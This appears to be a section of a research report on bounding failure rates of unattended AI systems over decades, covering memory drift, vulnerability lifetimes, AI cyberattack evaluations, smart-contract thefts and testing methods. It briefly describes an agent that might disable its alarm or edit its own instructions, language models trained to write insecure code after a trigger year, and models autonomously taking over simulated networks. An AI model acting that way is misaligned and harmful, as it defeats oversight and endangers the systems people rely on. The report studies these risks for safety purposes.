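Self-modification also undermines the original test, because the count of failure-free running restarts each time an agent changes its own tools, as it does after a fix. If an agent rewrites a tool every month, its current version never has more than a month of failure-free running behind it. An observer who knows only that the agent has run for a month without failure would give it a 0.4% chance of running for another 20 years without failing.

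Builders can limit what the agent is able to change. Akkil and colleagues recommend checks in the surrounding software that block forbidden actions regardless of what the agent has concluded. At the pipeline station, ordinary code could prevent the agent from switching off the alarm or editing its own instructions, even if it had written in its notes that it should.

A model's behaviour can also depend on the date without any change to its memory. Researchers have trained language models to behave normally when the prompt gives one year and to write insecure code when it gives a later one. A test that never presents the later year can therefore miss this failure.

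### Is this really ageing?

Time alone seems to have little effect on how well an agent recalls a stored fact. In AgingBench's 200-session runs, agents still answered 96% to 100% of questions correctly about attributes that had never changed, even with naive RAG. Accuracy fell when values kept changing. GPT-6 Luna using naive RAG gave the current value 97% of the time when there had been six versions, but only 32% of the time when there had been 30. When given the whole history, the model still gave the current value 83% of the time after 30 versions, but it correctly counted how often the value had changed only 6% of the time. An agent that needs to know how often a valve has stuck should therefore use ordinary code to keep count.

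A worn bearing can't become new again, whereas many changes in an agent's memory are reversible:

| Change | Does it keep growing? | Would a restart with the original memory undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Similar entries crowd out the right one | While similar entries keep arriving | Yes |
| Rewriting drops facts | With each lossy rewrite | Only facts from before deployment |
| Old values remain in use | As the world changes | No, the original values may be older still |
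| The goal drifts during a long task | Possibly, while the text gets longer | Yes |
| The agent adds rules and tools | Until something limits it | Yes, if the restart also restores the original files |

An ordinary restart leaves the agent's notes in place, and erasing them removes the bad notes along with everything the agent has learned about the site. A compromise is to keep a separate log of raw readings and events that the agent can't edit, and to rebuild the memory from that log at intervals. The rebuilt memory may repeat some of the old mistakes, but the log still preserves the original evidence.

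Regular resets also make testing easier. If the station returns to its original memory every 90 days, it goes through about 81 such periods in 20 years. To show a 99% chance that no memory fault disables it, the builders would need about 24,000 test runs of 90 days without a failure. That is still about 6,000 unit-years, but no copy has to run longer than three months.

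## How does the risk change as attackers improve?

The causes of failure described so far, such as corrosion and changes in the world, are unintentional. An attacker tries to make the system fail, and the usual statistics don't account for that.

The zero-failure bound assumes the same mix of inputs in service as in the test, but an attacker picks the rare input that triggers a fault. The hazard also depends more on the date and the attackers' effort than on the system's age. If attackers have better tools in 2040, a three-year-old station and a thirteen-year-old one running the same software are equally exposed.

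An attack that works against one copy of a program usually works against all of them. A thousand identical stations that run for a year without a break-in therefore give about one year of evidence about one design, rather than a thousand unit-years.

A year without a break-in may be weak evidence that a system is secure. The rate of break-ins is the number of attempts per year multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds, so a clean record could mean that the system is strong or that nobody tried. If 3,000 independent attempts all failed, the owner could conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of success was at most one in a thousand. Twenty years without an attempt would provide no evidence about that chance.

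### How long do flaws stay hidden?

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code that uses it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the US research organisation RAND, analysed about 200 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. More than half of the vulnerabilities were still unknown to the public. The study used the Kaplan–Meier method to estimate how long such vulnerabilities stay secret, treating those still secret as censored records.

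The vulnerabilities stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years after the group discovered them. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and a quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. Once the group had found a vulnerability, it took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit.

In a typical year, other people found and disclosed 5.7% of the vulnerabilities the group was holding. At that pace, 69% would become public within 20 years. A constant rate based on the average life of 6.9 years gives 94%. Both estimates extrapolate beyond the 14 years of data.

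Disclosing a vulnerability usually leads to a fix when people maintain the software, but in an unattended system, attackers learn about a flaw that nobody will repair. Ablon and Bogart call vulnerabilities "immortal" if they are in software that the vendor no longer maintains, which makes every vulnerability in an unattended system immortal. In *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days*, Schneier (2024) quotes an intelligence-agency finding that attackers have most success with a vulnerability in the two years after its disclosure. It then becomes less useful as owners patch or replace their systems, but nobody would patch or replace an unattended one.

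Other studies measure the time from a programmer's mistake to its correction. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, examined 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects and found an average lifetime of about four years. Project averages ranged from two years for the Chromium browser to almost nine for the network tool Tcpdump. The lifetimes roughly followed a constant-hazard curve, meaning that a flaw's chance of being corrected in a given year depended little on its age. If the same applied to a station's software, a flaw present when the builders left would take another four years, on average, to come to light.

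These averages leave out flaws that nobody has found yet. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) reports a median of 4.2 years for three cryptographic libraries and treats its figures as lower bounds for that reason.

Code can become safer with age if people maintain it. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, found that the operating system OpenBSD became less vulnerable over 22 years. A copy installed in the first year and never updated would have missed all the fixes made during that time.

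### The honeymoon

Users usually report ordinary bugs fastest just after a program's release. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) found a different pattern for vulnerabilities across 700 releases of 38 popular software packages. In 62% of the releases, more time passed before the first vulnerability appeared than between the first and the second. They called this initial quiet period the honeymoon, and its median length was 110 days.

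Seventy-seven percent of the first vulnerabilities also affected earlier versions, where nobody had noticed them, so most were not easy flaws that the developers had just introduced. Clark and colleagues conclude that in this early period, attackers' familiarity with a program matters more than the quality of its code.

A six-month test may therefore fall largely within the honeymoon period. An unusual program on a remote station might have a much longer one, because few people would study it. But the station probably also runs a common operating system and network software, which attackers already know well. Its owner will never release a new version, so attackers can keep studying the same code for 20 years.

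### Old code in 2026

Even a rate that has been steady for years can change quickly. In *Security Fix Dynamics*, Beale (2026) measured how often Linux kernel developers fixed code of a given age. Claude models carried out the analysis under his direction. The rates hardly changed from 2019 to 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, developers were fixing code more than six months old at about three times the earlier rate, after adjustment for better record-keeping.

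The increase was greatest for the oldest code. About 25% of the security flaws that developers fixed in 2026 were more than ten years old, up from about 16%. The increase was bigger in the kernel's central parts, which experts had examined most closely, than in its device drivers.

The old code had not changed, so Beale attributes the rise to better detection. The evidence that AI caused it is strong but circumstantial. Contributors declared AI assistance in about 30% of the fixes to older code, and first-time contributors wrote twelve times as many fixes to older code as they had three quarters earlier.

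Nobody can tell yet how the rate will change. Beale found that exponential growth, steady growth and a curve that levels off all fitted the 2026 data equally well. By the end of 2027, the rate would be about 25 times the historical rate under exponential growth, 8 times under steady growth and 5 times if growth levels off.

These figures count repairs, not attacks, and more repairs are good for a maintained system. But a station still running a 2025 copy of the kernel would have the unrepaired flaws, and anyone could find them by reading the published fixes. RAND estimated that industrial control systems receive a minor software update every 178 days on average. At that rate, an unattended system would miss about 41 updates in 20 years.

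### The falling cost of an attack

AI systems can also carry out attacks. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done this before. The attack had 32 steps, and the institute estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version of the model also broke into a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. An industrial control system is closer than a company network to what an attacker would face at a pipeline station.

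The AI Security Institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no planted way in. In the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), both models took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

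Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. This result implies, with 95% confidence, that the chance of success under those conditions was at least 78%.

The conditions favoured the attacker because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against misuse, a setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching, which is also true of an unattended system. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. The owner of an unattended system can do that only before leaving it.

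### Programs that nobody can patch

Blockchains provide something close to an experiment on unattended software under attack. These public ledgers run smart contracts, which are programs that hold digital money and pay it out automatically. Often nobody can change a contract after its developers publish it. Anyone can see how much money it holds, so attackers have a clear reason to target it.

Truebit's contract sold digital tokens and bought them back. It had been in service for almost five years when an attacker took $26 million in January 2026, according to Protos' *Legacy DeFi platforms lose $27M as hacking spree continues into 2026* (2026). The contract calculated the price of new tokens using numbers that had a maximum size. Rekt's *Truebit* (2026) explains that a large enough order made the calculation overflow and return a price of zero. The attacker obtained the tokens for almost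 nothing and sold them back to the contract for real money. An ordinary customer would never have placed such an order, so years of normal use couldn't reveal the flaw.

Aztec Connect's developers retired their contract in March 2023 and gave up the keys needed to change it. An attacker exploited it three years later (Halborn, 2026). The contract checked a proof for one set of transactions but could then apply a different set.

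| Contract | History | Theft | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearn, early vault | More than 2,100 days old | December 2025 | $0.3 million |
| Truebit | Almost five years old | January 2026 | $26 million |
| Transit Finance | From 2022, later retired | May 2026 | $1.9 million |
| Aztec Connect | Retired in March 2023 | June 2026 | $2.1 million |

The age of the Yearn contract comes from Rekt's *Yearn*. The contract's loss and the Transit Finance figures come from a list on Digital Money Box.

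A large prize doesn't guarantee that somebody will find a flaw quickly. Truebit's contract had once held about $140 million. samczsun's *Uncovering a Four Year Old Bug* describes a critical flaw in contracts that were more than four years old and managed over a billion dollars. The person who found that flaw reported it.

These cases show that failures can come after years of safe operation, but they don't give a failure rate because the list leaves out old contracts that haven't failed. CryptoSlate's *The next DeFi drain could come from legacy contracts everyone forgot* notes that theft databases classify thefts by technical cause and don't record whether the developers had retired the contract. Researchers could estimate a survival curve from the ledger, which records when each contract started and how much it held. They would have to treat contracts emptied by their owners as censored,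 but some owners may have emptied them because they suspected a flaw.

AI may be speeding up the search through old contracts, though its role in the recent thefts is only speculation. In a test by Anthropic, ten AI models together produced working exploits for 207 of 405 contracts with known vulnerabilities, with simulated thefts totaling $550 million. Some of the models' training data may have included accounts of the original thefts.

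### Attacks on the model itself

An attacker can also leave the software alone and look for inputs that the trained model gets wrong. Malware detectors have the longest record of such attacks, because malware writers keep changing their programs to avoid detection.

Many early studies overestimated how well malware detectors would do because they mixed apps from several years before splitting them into training and test sets. A detector could therefore learn from malware that appeared later than the samples in its test. In 2019 Feargus Pendlebury and colleagues published TESSERACT, a method for testing detectors in time order. They trained detectors on Android apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from each month of the next two years. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are right. One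 well-known detector scored about 0.9 on mixed data but averaged only about 0.6 over the two years.

In 2023 Yizheng Chen and colleagues trained a detector on one year of Android apps, and its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. Legitimate apps change too, so attackers didn't cause the whole decline in either study. Both teams slowed the decline by retraining on recent apps that experts had labelled, which isn't possible for a frozen model.

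Defences built into models have a poor record against determined attackers. Researchers have published many such defences, and attackers who knew how one worked have often found a way around it.

A frozen model is also easy to practise on. An attacker who steals one station, or obtains a copy of its weights, can try millions of inputs in private without setting off an alarm. Any input that makes the detector miss a leak will probably work at every other station for as long as they run.

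### A simple model

Suppose attackers make a serious attempts per year on a design, and each has a chance p of succeeding. The hazard at time t is

h(t) = a × p(t)

If attackers improve steadily, p is multiplied by a factor g every year, so p(t) = p₀ × g^t until it reaches its maximum of 1. Up to that point, the cumulative hazard is

H(t) = a × p₀ × (g^t − 1) / ln g

For example, let there be two attempts a year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success at the start. The chance that at least one attempt has succeeded is then:

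| Yearly growth in p | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 25% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 7.2% | 54% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 3.2% | 24% | nearly 100% |
| 100% | 0.3% | 8.6% | 95% | nearly 100% |

The first-year risk is almost the same in every row. Even someone who watched 1,000 different designs for a year would see two or three break-ins in each case, too few to tell whether the long-term risk is low or very high.

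AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks has grown quickly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Sol succeeded on 15% of medium challenges and 17% of hard ones, while Astra succeeded on 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. If p doubled like this once a year, the bottom row would apply. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could do with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Task length isn't the same as the chance of breaking into a particular station, and nobody knows how long either trend will last.

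Growth may also come in jumps. If p stayed constant for seven years, tripled once and then stayed constant again, the 20-year risk would be 8.8%. That is far below the 54% from 25% growth every year, so whether attackers keep improving matters more than a single jump.

The number of attempts probably won't stay constant either. If attacks become cheaper, more people will try them. If the number of attempts and the chance that each one succeeds both grow by 25% a year, the hazard grows by about 56% a year.

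In the model, a method that works on one station works on all identical stations, so an owner with 100 of them has a 54% chance of losing all 100. If each station instead faced an independent 54% risk, the owner would expect to lose about 54 and would almost certainly keep some.

### What keeps the risk down?

Isolation reduces the number of attempts. If a station accepts no incoming connections, an attacker has to travel to it or interfere with what its sensors pick up. Suppose this cuts serious attempts from two a year to one in 50 years. The 20-year risk with 25% growth then falls from 54% to 0.8%. Even if every attempt succeeded, the risk would be 33%. Limiting attempts therefore limits the risk however skilled attackers become, which estimating p cannot do.

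In a talk on the RAND study, Ablon (2017) recommended physical isolation and warned that virtual isolation, in which software keeps programs apart on the same computer, doesn't necessarily work. But the owner of a physically isolated station can't repair it remotely.

A small interface gives attackers less code to search for flaws. If outsiders can reach only 500 lines of a 20,000-line program, they have a fortieth as much to search. The station can also reject any input outside a narrow range before other code processes it. A limit on order size would have stopped the attack on Truebit.

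Many unattended systems are protected by having little worth stealing, but this protection weakens as attacks become cheaper. A rational thief attacks when the prize multiplied by the chance of success exceeds the cost. At a 10% chance of success, a $100,000 attack is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds $1 million, but a $50 attack is worthwhile for any prize above $500. Attackers have already gone after small sums, including about $100,000 from Huma Finance's retired contracts in May 2026. Some attackers also have motives other than money, so a leak detector that interests no one today could become a target in a war twelve years from now.

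Formally proved code comes with a mathematical proof that it has certain properties, such as never writing outside its own memory. If the proof and its assumptions are right, p stays at zero for attacks that depend on breaking those properties, however much attackers improve. This makes proofs especially valuable for a system that nobody will update.

A proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to state. A proof that ruled out arithmetic overflow would have protected Truebit but not Aztec Connect, whose developers needed to prove that the contract applied exactly the transactions it had checked. At the pipeline station, engineers could prove properties of the code that receives messages and closes the valve. They can't prove that the system correctly judges whether an image shows a leak, because nobody has a complete mathematical definition of what a leak looks like.

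## Which evaluations could bound a failure rate over decades?

Proofs cover only part of an unattended system, so its builders depend on tests for the rest. Ideally, a test would give an upper limit, meaning the highest failure rate over the whole service life that is still compatible with the evidence. Many methods give only a forecast, a best guess that the true rate may well exceed. Most methods also cover only one or two causes of failure, so an owner needs to use several.

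### Replaying the past

A backtest trains a model on data up to a past date and scores it on the years that followed, as the studies of school portraits did. Its value for the next 20 years depends on how long test results stay informative. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) measured this for language models.

Researchers ran 19 open models on 12 sets of dated tasks, including classifying patents, matching citations in court decisions and rating the severity of software flaws. A typical set spans about 15 years. They predicted each model's score on one year's tasks from its score on tasks from one to eight years earlier, and the errors grew as that gap widened. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, the average error was 8 percentage points for predictions from the previous month's results and 19 points for predictions from results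 a year old.

They also compared ways of predicting the next year's score from all the earlier ones:

| Prediction for next year | Average error (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Average of all earlier years | 3.1 |
| Straight line through earlier years | 2.8 |
| Last year's score | 2.0 |
| Chronos-2, a general forecasting model | 1.9 |

Accounting for dates cut the average error by more than a third, but nearly all of that gain came from using the latest score. Extending the trend in a straight line did worse than assuming no change, even one year ahead. The latest results are also better than the average over all years for choosing which model to install. On one task, choosing by that average would have meant installing a Llama model in all 11 test years, although a Qwen model was the best in 10 of them.

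The one to eight years refer to the age of the tasks, not the models. All 19 models came out in 2024 or 2025, so their training data probably included text from most of the test years. In an experiment closer to a backtest, Thomas and colleagues trained small models on web text from single years, starting in 2013. The models did worse the further the test year was from their training year, and they did worse on years after it than on years equally far before it. Builders have no future data, so those who test a model on old data instead will tend to be too optimistic.

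A record covering 15 years of change contains 15 one-year changes, three non-overlapping five-year changes and no 20-year change. If yearly changes are independent, a typical error of 2 points after one year grows to about 9 points after 20 years. If the changes all go in the same direction, the error grows to 40 points. The record may be enough to tell which pattern held in the past, but not which will hold in the future.

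In practice, a backtest can forecast a failure rate but can't put an upper limit on it. It could give a limit only if the next 20 years were no more likely to be the worst than any earlier 20-year period. With n earlier periods, the chance that the next one is worse than all of them would then be 1/(n + 1). Reducing this chance to 5% would take 19 separate periods, or 380 years of records. Following 19 different tasks over the same 20 years would not fully substitute for these records, because a single event such as a pandemic can affect many tasks at once.

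### Ageing hardware in an oven

Engineers can make hardware age faster by heating it. Many parts fail through slow chemical reactions or the movement of atoms in metal, and heat speeds up both. The Arrhenius law gives the rate of such a process at absolute temperature T:

rate = A × exp(−E/(kT))

Here A is a constant for the process, E is its activation energy (the energy barrier that the atoms must cross), and k is Boltzmann's constant, 0.0000862 electronvolts per kelvin. If a part fails once a certain amount of damage has built up, its lifetime is inversely proportional to this rate. Dividing the rate in the oven by the rate in the field removes A and gives the acceleration factor:

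AF = exp((E/k) × (1/T_field − 1/T_oven))

Suppose a station's circuit board stays at 25 °C (298 K) in the field, and the builders test it at 85 °C (358 K). With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption for electronics, the board ages about 96 times as fast in the test as in the field, so 76 days of testing age it by about 20 years.

Unlike testing more copies, this ages each board by the equivalent of 20 years in the field. If 300 boards all survive the 76 days, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% will fail in this way over the whole 20 years.

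The limit depends heavily on E. If the true value is 0.5 electronvolts instead of 0.7, the factor is 26, and the same test represents only about five and a half years. Engineers can estimate E by ageing boards at several temperatures and comparing how long they last, but each way of failing has its own E, and some hardly respond to heat. The silver sulphide that broke the resistors on the Titan supercomputer needs sulphur from the surroundings to form, so a test in clean air might not have revealed that defect. Too much heat can also cause failures that would never happen in the field, such as melted plastic.

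### Stress tests for a trained model

Pan and colleagues describe three ways to accelerate tests of AI, based on earlier work by Hong and colleagues. Testers can give the system more tasks, corrupt its inputs, or put it in harsher conditions, such as bad weather or faulty tools. For agents, these conditions include damaged memories and web pages that contain traps.

Giving the system more tasks is the easiest approach to convert into years of operation. The camera station's 438,000 images would take 73 minutes at 100 images a second. An agent that normally runs one session a day could complete 20 years of sessions, or 7,300, in 25 days if each took five minutes. AgingBench, the benchmark of agent memory, has at most 200 sessions. The longer test could reveal a memory system that collapses after its 3,000th session. But someone would have to invent 20 years of plausible events, so the result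 would be a forecast that depends on those events.

Testing a model on corrupted inputs shows which kinds of damage it tolerates. In one experiment that Pan and colleagues summarise, researchers attacked an image classifier with measured amounts of harmful noise and retrained it during the attack. Its accuracy fell, then recovered as the classifier adapted, but a frozen model can't adapt in this way.

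To get a failure rate from such a test, the builders must extrapolate from heavy stress to normal conditions. Suppose a classifier makes 8% errors at noise level 8 and 2% at level 4, and normal images have a noise level of 1. If the error rate is proportional to a power of the noise level, the two results imply 0.13% errors on normal images. If it grows exponentially, they imply 0.71%, more than five times as high. Both curves fit the two measurements exactly. Chemistry gives a reason to prefer one formula for a heated circuit board, but no comparable theory exists for a neural network.

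Even the right curve wouldn't include time. The Arrhenius law can convert hours in a hot oven into years in the field because the same reaction takes place in both, only at different speeds. Adding noise to an image doesn't reproduce how images will have changed by 2045, and nobody has a law for how many years of drift a given amount of noise represents. Pan and colleagues write that researchers must check what they learn from simulated tasks and invented faults against field records before using it to estimate failure rates.

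Ageing sensors are a partial exception, because engineers can measure how fast they deteriorate. Engineers can stress-test the leak detector to find the calibration error at which it starts to miss a small leak, then use ageing data for the pressure sensor to work out how many years that error takes to build up.

### Setting the clock forward

Faults that depend on the date are much easier to test for. Twenty years contain about 7,300 midnights. The builders can set a station's clock to five minutes before each one and let the station work for ten minutes. This takes 51 days on one copy, or about 12 hours on 100 copies. Starting before midnight matters because some programs fail only if the date changes while they are running.

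Such a test would reveal the 2038 limit on 32-bit time and any digital certificate that expires during service. One pass per date is enough if the program always behaves the same way from the same starting state. The test needs no statistics and rules out a class of faults for the full 20 years.

Changing the clock affects only some of the things that depend on time. A station that takes the date from GPS needs a simulated signal, or the receiver will restore the true date. Counters that track how long the system has been running need separate tests. The builders also have to test date changes together with conditions that develop over a long run, because a fault may require both a certain date and a nearly full disk.

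Evaluators can give a language model the same inputs dated to each of the next 20 years and compare its answers. This could expose a model trained to write insecure code from a certain year on. But the inputs would still describe today's events, only with a future date, so the test can't measure drift.

### Breaking things on purpose

Some faults will certainly occur in 20 years, and what matters is whether the system recovers. In fault injection, engineers flip bits in memory, cut the power, fill the disk or disconnect a sensor, then record what happens. If faults arrive at a rate f and the system recovers from a fraction c of them, the rate of failures is

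f × (1 − c)

The zero-failure bound works here too. If a station recovers from all of n injected faults, the builders can say with 95% confidence that 1 − c is at most 3/n. If two faults a year occur in service, the station will face 40 in 20 years. For a 99% chance of recovering from all 40, 1 − c must be at most 0.00025. To show that with 95% confidence, the builders would have to inject 12,000 faults and see the station recover from every one. At two minutes each, these tests would take 17 days.

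This gives an upper limit only if the injected faults resemble the real ones and the builders know f. Titan's failure rate rose 84-fold in a few years, and an error that large in f would make the limit 84 times too low.

Faults can also spread between components. Pan and colleagues describe a driving simulator in which researchers injected errors into the software that detects objects and works out the car's position. Errors in one part set off errors in others, and statistical models that treated the parts as independent fitted the results less well. In another experiment they cite, researchers interfered with an agent's network connections and found that reliability depended on both the model and the software around it. Engineers therefore need to inject faults into the complete station, sometimes several at once.

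### Forecasting errors too rare to see

A test with no errors still contains information about how close the system came to making one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this information to predict behaviour that may appear only after many more queries than testers can try. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. The paper defines a query's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour.

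Their procedure, the Gumbel-tail method, has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of queries, typically between 100 and 1,000.
2. Estimate p for each query, by sampling many answers or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to its words.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b.
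5. Extend the line to the share 1/n, read off the score, and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest values follow a Gumbel distribution, whose tail is nearly straight on this scale.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. A line through these two points gives the following forecasts:

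| Number of queries | Forecast for the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |

Someone who looked only at the answers to the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries that tried to get Claude models to explain how to make 19 dangerous substances. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. With 900 test queries and 90,000 later ones, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

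About a third of the forecasts of the riskiest query were too low, so the method doesn't give an upper limit. The researchers extrapolated to at most 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. An agent that runs one session a day for 20 years would run 7,300 sessions, which is within that range after a test of 100. The method is harder to apply to a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same image, because p is then either 0 or 1 for each image. Its builders would need another measure of how close it came to an error, such as the probability it gave to the wrong answer.

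The method extrapolates to a larger number of queries but assumes that the mix of queries in service is the same as in the test, which is its main weakness for a forecast over decades. Jones and colleagues suggest collecting realistic queries in a trial release, but note that this doesn't deal with changes over time.

### Letting a few units go first

Owners often install a few units, watch them for a while, and install more if nothing goes wrong. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how much confidence this justifies, using conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the worst case.

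Let P be the assessor's initial confidence that the system has no dangerous fault at all. The system then runs for a time T without a failure, and the owner wants to run it for a further kT. If it does have a fault, let x be the chance that the fault would have stayed hidden so far. The chance that it also stays hidden during the further time is x^(k+1) in total. Given the clean record, the chance of a future failure is therefore

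(1 − P)(x − x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P)x)

Nobody knows x, so the method uses whichever value makes the result largest. Bishop and colleagues turned this into a table of the initial confidence an assessor needs:

| Future operation compared with past | For a 90% chance of no failure | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Equal | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times | 84% | 92% | 98% |
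| 10 times | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 times | 89% | 95% | 99% |

An assessor who starts out 92% sure can therefore have 95% confidence in the next 25 years after watching a fixed fleet for five years without a failure. In the bottom row, nearly all of the confidence comes from the initial belief rather than the observation.

A six-month test of one station before 20 years of service is close to that case. For an assessor who starts 90% sure that the station has no fault, the highest chance of a failure falls only from 10% to 9%. Testing 100 copies for six months reduces it to 1.3% for any single station. But the chance that at least one station fails during the 20 years is still up to 9%, because the fleet will run 40 times as long in service as in testing.

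A failure-free record also supports confidence over less calendar time while a fleet is growing. If a factory delivers units at a constant rate, the factor k shrinks to √(k + 1) − 1. A factor of 5 becomes 1.45, so a year without failures supports confidence for about the next 17 months.

Within its assumptions, the method gives an upper limit that the owner can update every year. But the system and its use must stay the same, and a single failure invalidates the argument. Bishop and colleagues consider the method suitable for machines such as a self-driving crane in a factory, and for cars on public roads only in the early stages. They don't expect a trained model to be free of faults, but think a simple safety monitor in a controlled setting could be. For a leak detector, such a monitor might be a mechanical valve that closes when the pressure drops sharply.

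The assumption of a constant failure rate can also be wrong. A pilot group installed five years before the other units gives five years' warning of wear, but it gives no warning about year 19 until it reaches that age.

*Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), a talk about self-driving cars, argued that phased deployment and arguments from probable perfection "won't work the way you hope they will", and that testing without a safety driver is unsafe. An unattended system has no equivalent of a safety driver, so its pilot group would have to run where a failure would do little harm.

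Doubt about the initial safety argument can affect the estimated failure probability more than anything else. Strigini (2025) gives the example of a safety case for a failure probability of one in 10 million, with a 10% chance that the case is wrong and the true figure is one in 100. The owner should then believe the failure probability is about one in 1,000. He suggests preparing a weaker backup claim. If separate evidence guaranteed a failure probability of no more than one in 10,000 even when the main argument was wrong, the estimate would fall to about one in 100,000. Safe operation then lowers it further.

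### Using old evidence after conditions change

When conditions change, an owner can discard the earlier record or count only part of it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) shows how much of it can count if the new conditions are probably no worse than the old ones.

In their example, a self-driving car has driven through a winter without failure and will now drive through a summer in the same city. Difficult scenes, such as those with rain or poor visibility, make up 9% of driving in summer and 14% in winter. The assessor is 90% sure that the car is at least as safe in summer, and initially 80% sure that it fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000. The assessor wants to support the claim that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000.

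With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, the worst-case confidence in this claim is 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 90%, as would adding about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving makes less and less difference.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar limit in their 2020 work on conservative inference. A car with 69 million fatality-free miles in one city could still need considerably more testing in a second city, even if the assessor was 80% sure that the second city was safer. Believing that the second city is safer is weaker than believing that the car meets its design goal there.

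Both calculations apply only if there is reason to think that conditions have not got worse, as with a move from winter to summer. The method could help the owner of an unattended system if, for example, a busy road near the station closes. But it can't extend the results of a 2026 test to 2046 if twenty years of drift and better attackers have made conditions more dangerous.

The record also has to be accurate. Salako and Muhammad point out that when a system intervenes, it changes the evidence about whether it needed to. If a car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary, and somebody has to work out what would have happened without it. In their example, a log of 50,000 decisions by a safety monitor contains four errors, two of them missed dangers. If a leak detector had the same log and 50 of the readings came from leaks, it would have missed 4%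 of the leaks. If the log gave only the total number of errors, the miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 8%. An unattended detector can't separate missed leaks from false alarms because it can't identify its own errors.

### Bringing sample units back

Airbags, missiles and fire suppression systems may sit unused for decades and then have to work once. Their makers therefore face a problem similar to hidden failure, and they deal with it by regularly testing a random sample from storage. *Defect Types and Surveillance Strategies for One-Shot Items*, a paper from Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, explains how this testing works.

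The calculation works like the zero-failure bound, with units in place of hours. If a share p of a large fleet is defective, the chance that a random sample of n units contains at least one defective unit is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a small fleet, testers use a formula that accounts for the pool of untested units shrinking as they sample. If they test 25 units out of 500 and find no defects, they have 93% confidence that at most 10% of the fleet is defective, 70% confidence that at most 5% is, and 23% confidence that at most 1% is.

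The United States no longer explodes nuclear weapons to test them, so its laboratories rely on samples. Sandia Lab News reported that they drew 11 weapons of each of nine types at random every year. *Weapons surveillance* (Coggeshall, 2021) describes how technicians at a plant in Texas take the weapons apart and how a few undergo tests that destroy their components. A Los Alamos engineer told Coggeshall that the sampling has a 90% chance of detecting, within two years, a defect present in 10% of the stockpile. This matches the calculation for two years' sample of 22 weapons, which gives 1 − 0.9^22, or 90%. A defect present in 1% of the weapons would appear in such a sample only 20% of the time.

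Old results lose their value if defects develop with age. The Sandia paper calls these latent defects and gives the example of tiny gaps that grow inside a chip's wiring. Current flows normally until the gap cuts the wire, so performance gives no warning. Counting clean tests from early years would make the fleet look better than it is, and the paper recommends using only recent ones. An owner who wants 95% confidence that at most 1% of a large fleet has failed needs about 300 clean units from recent tests, which would take 27 years to collect at 11 units a year.

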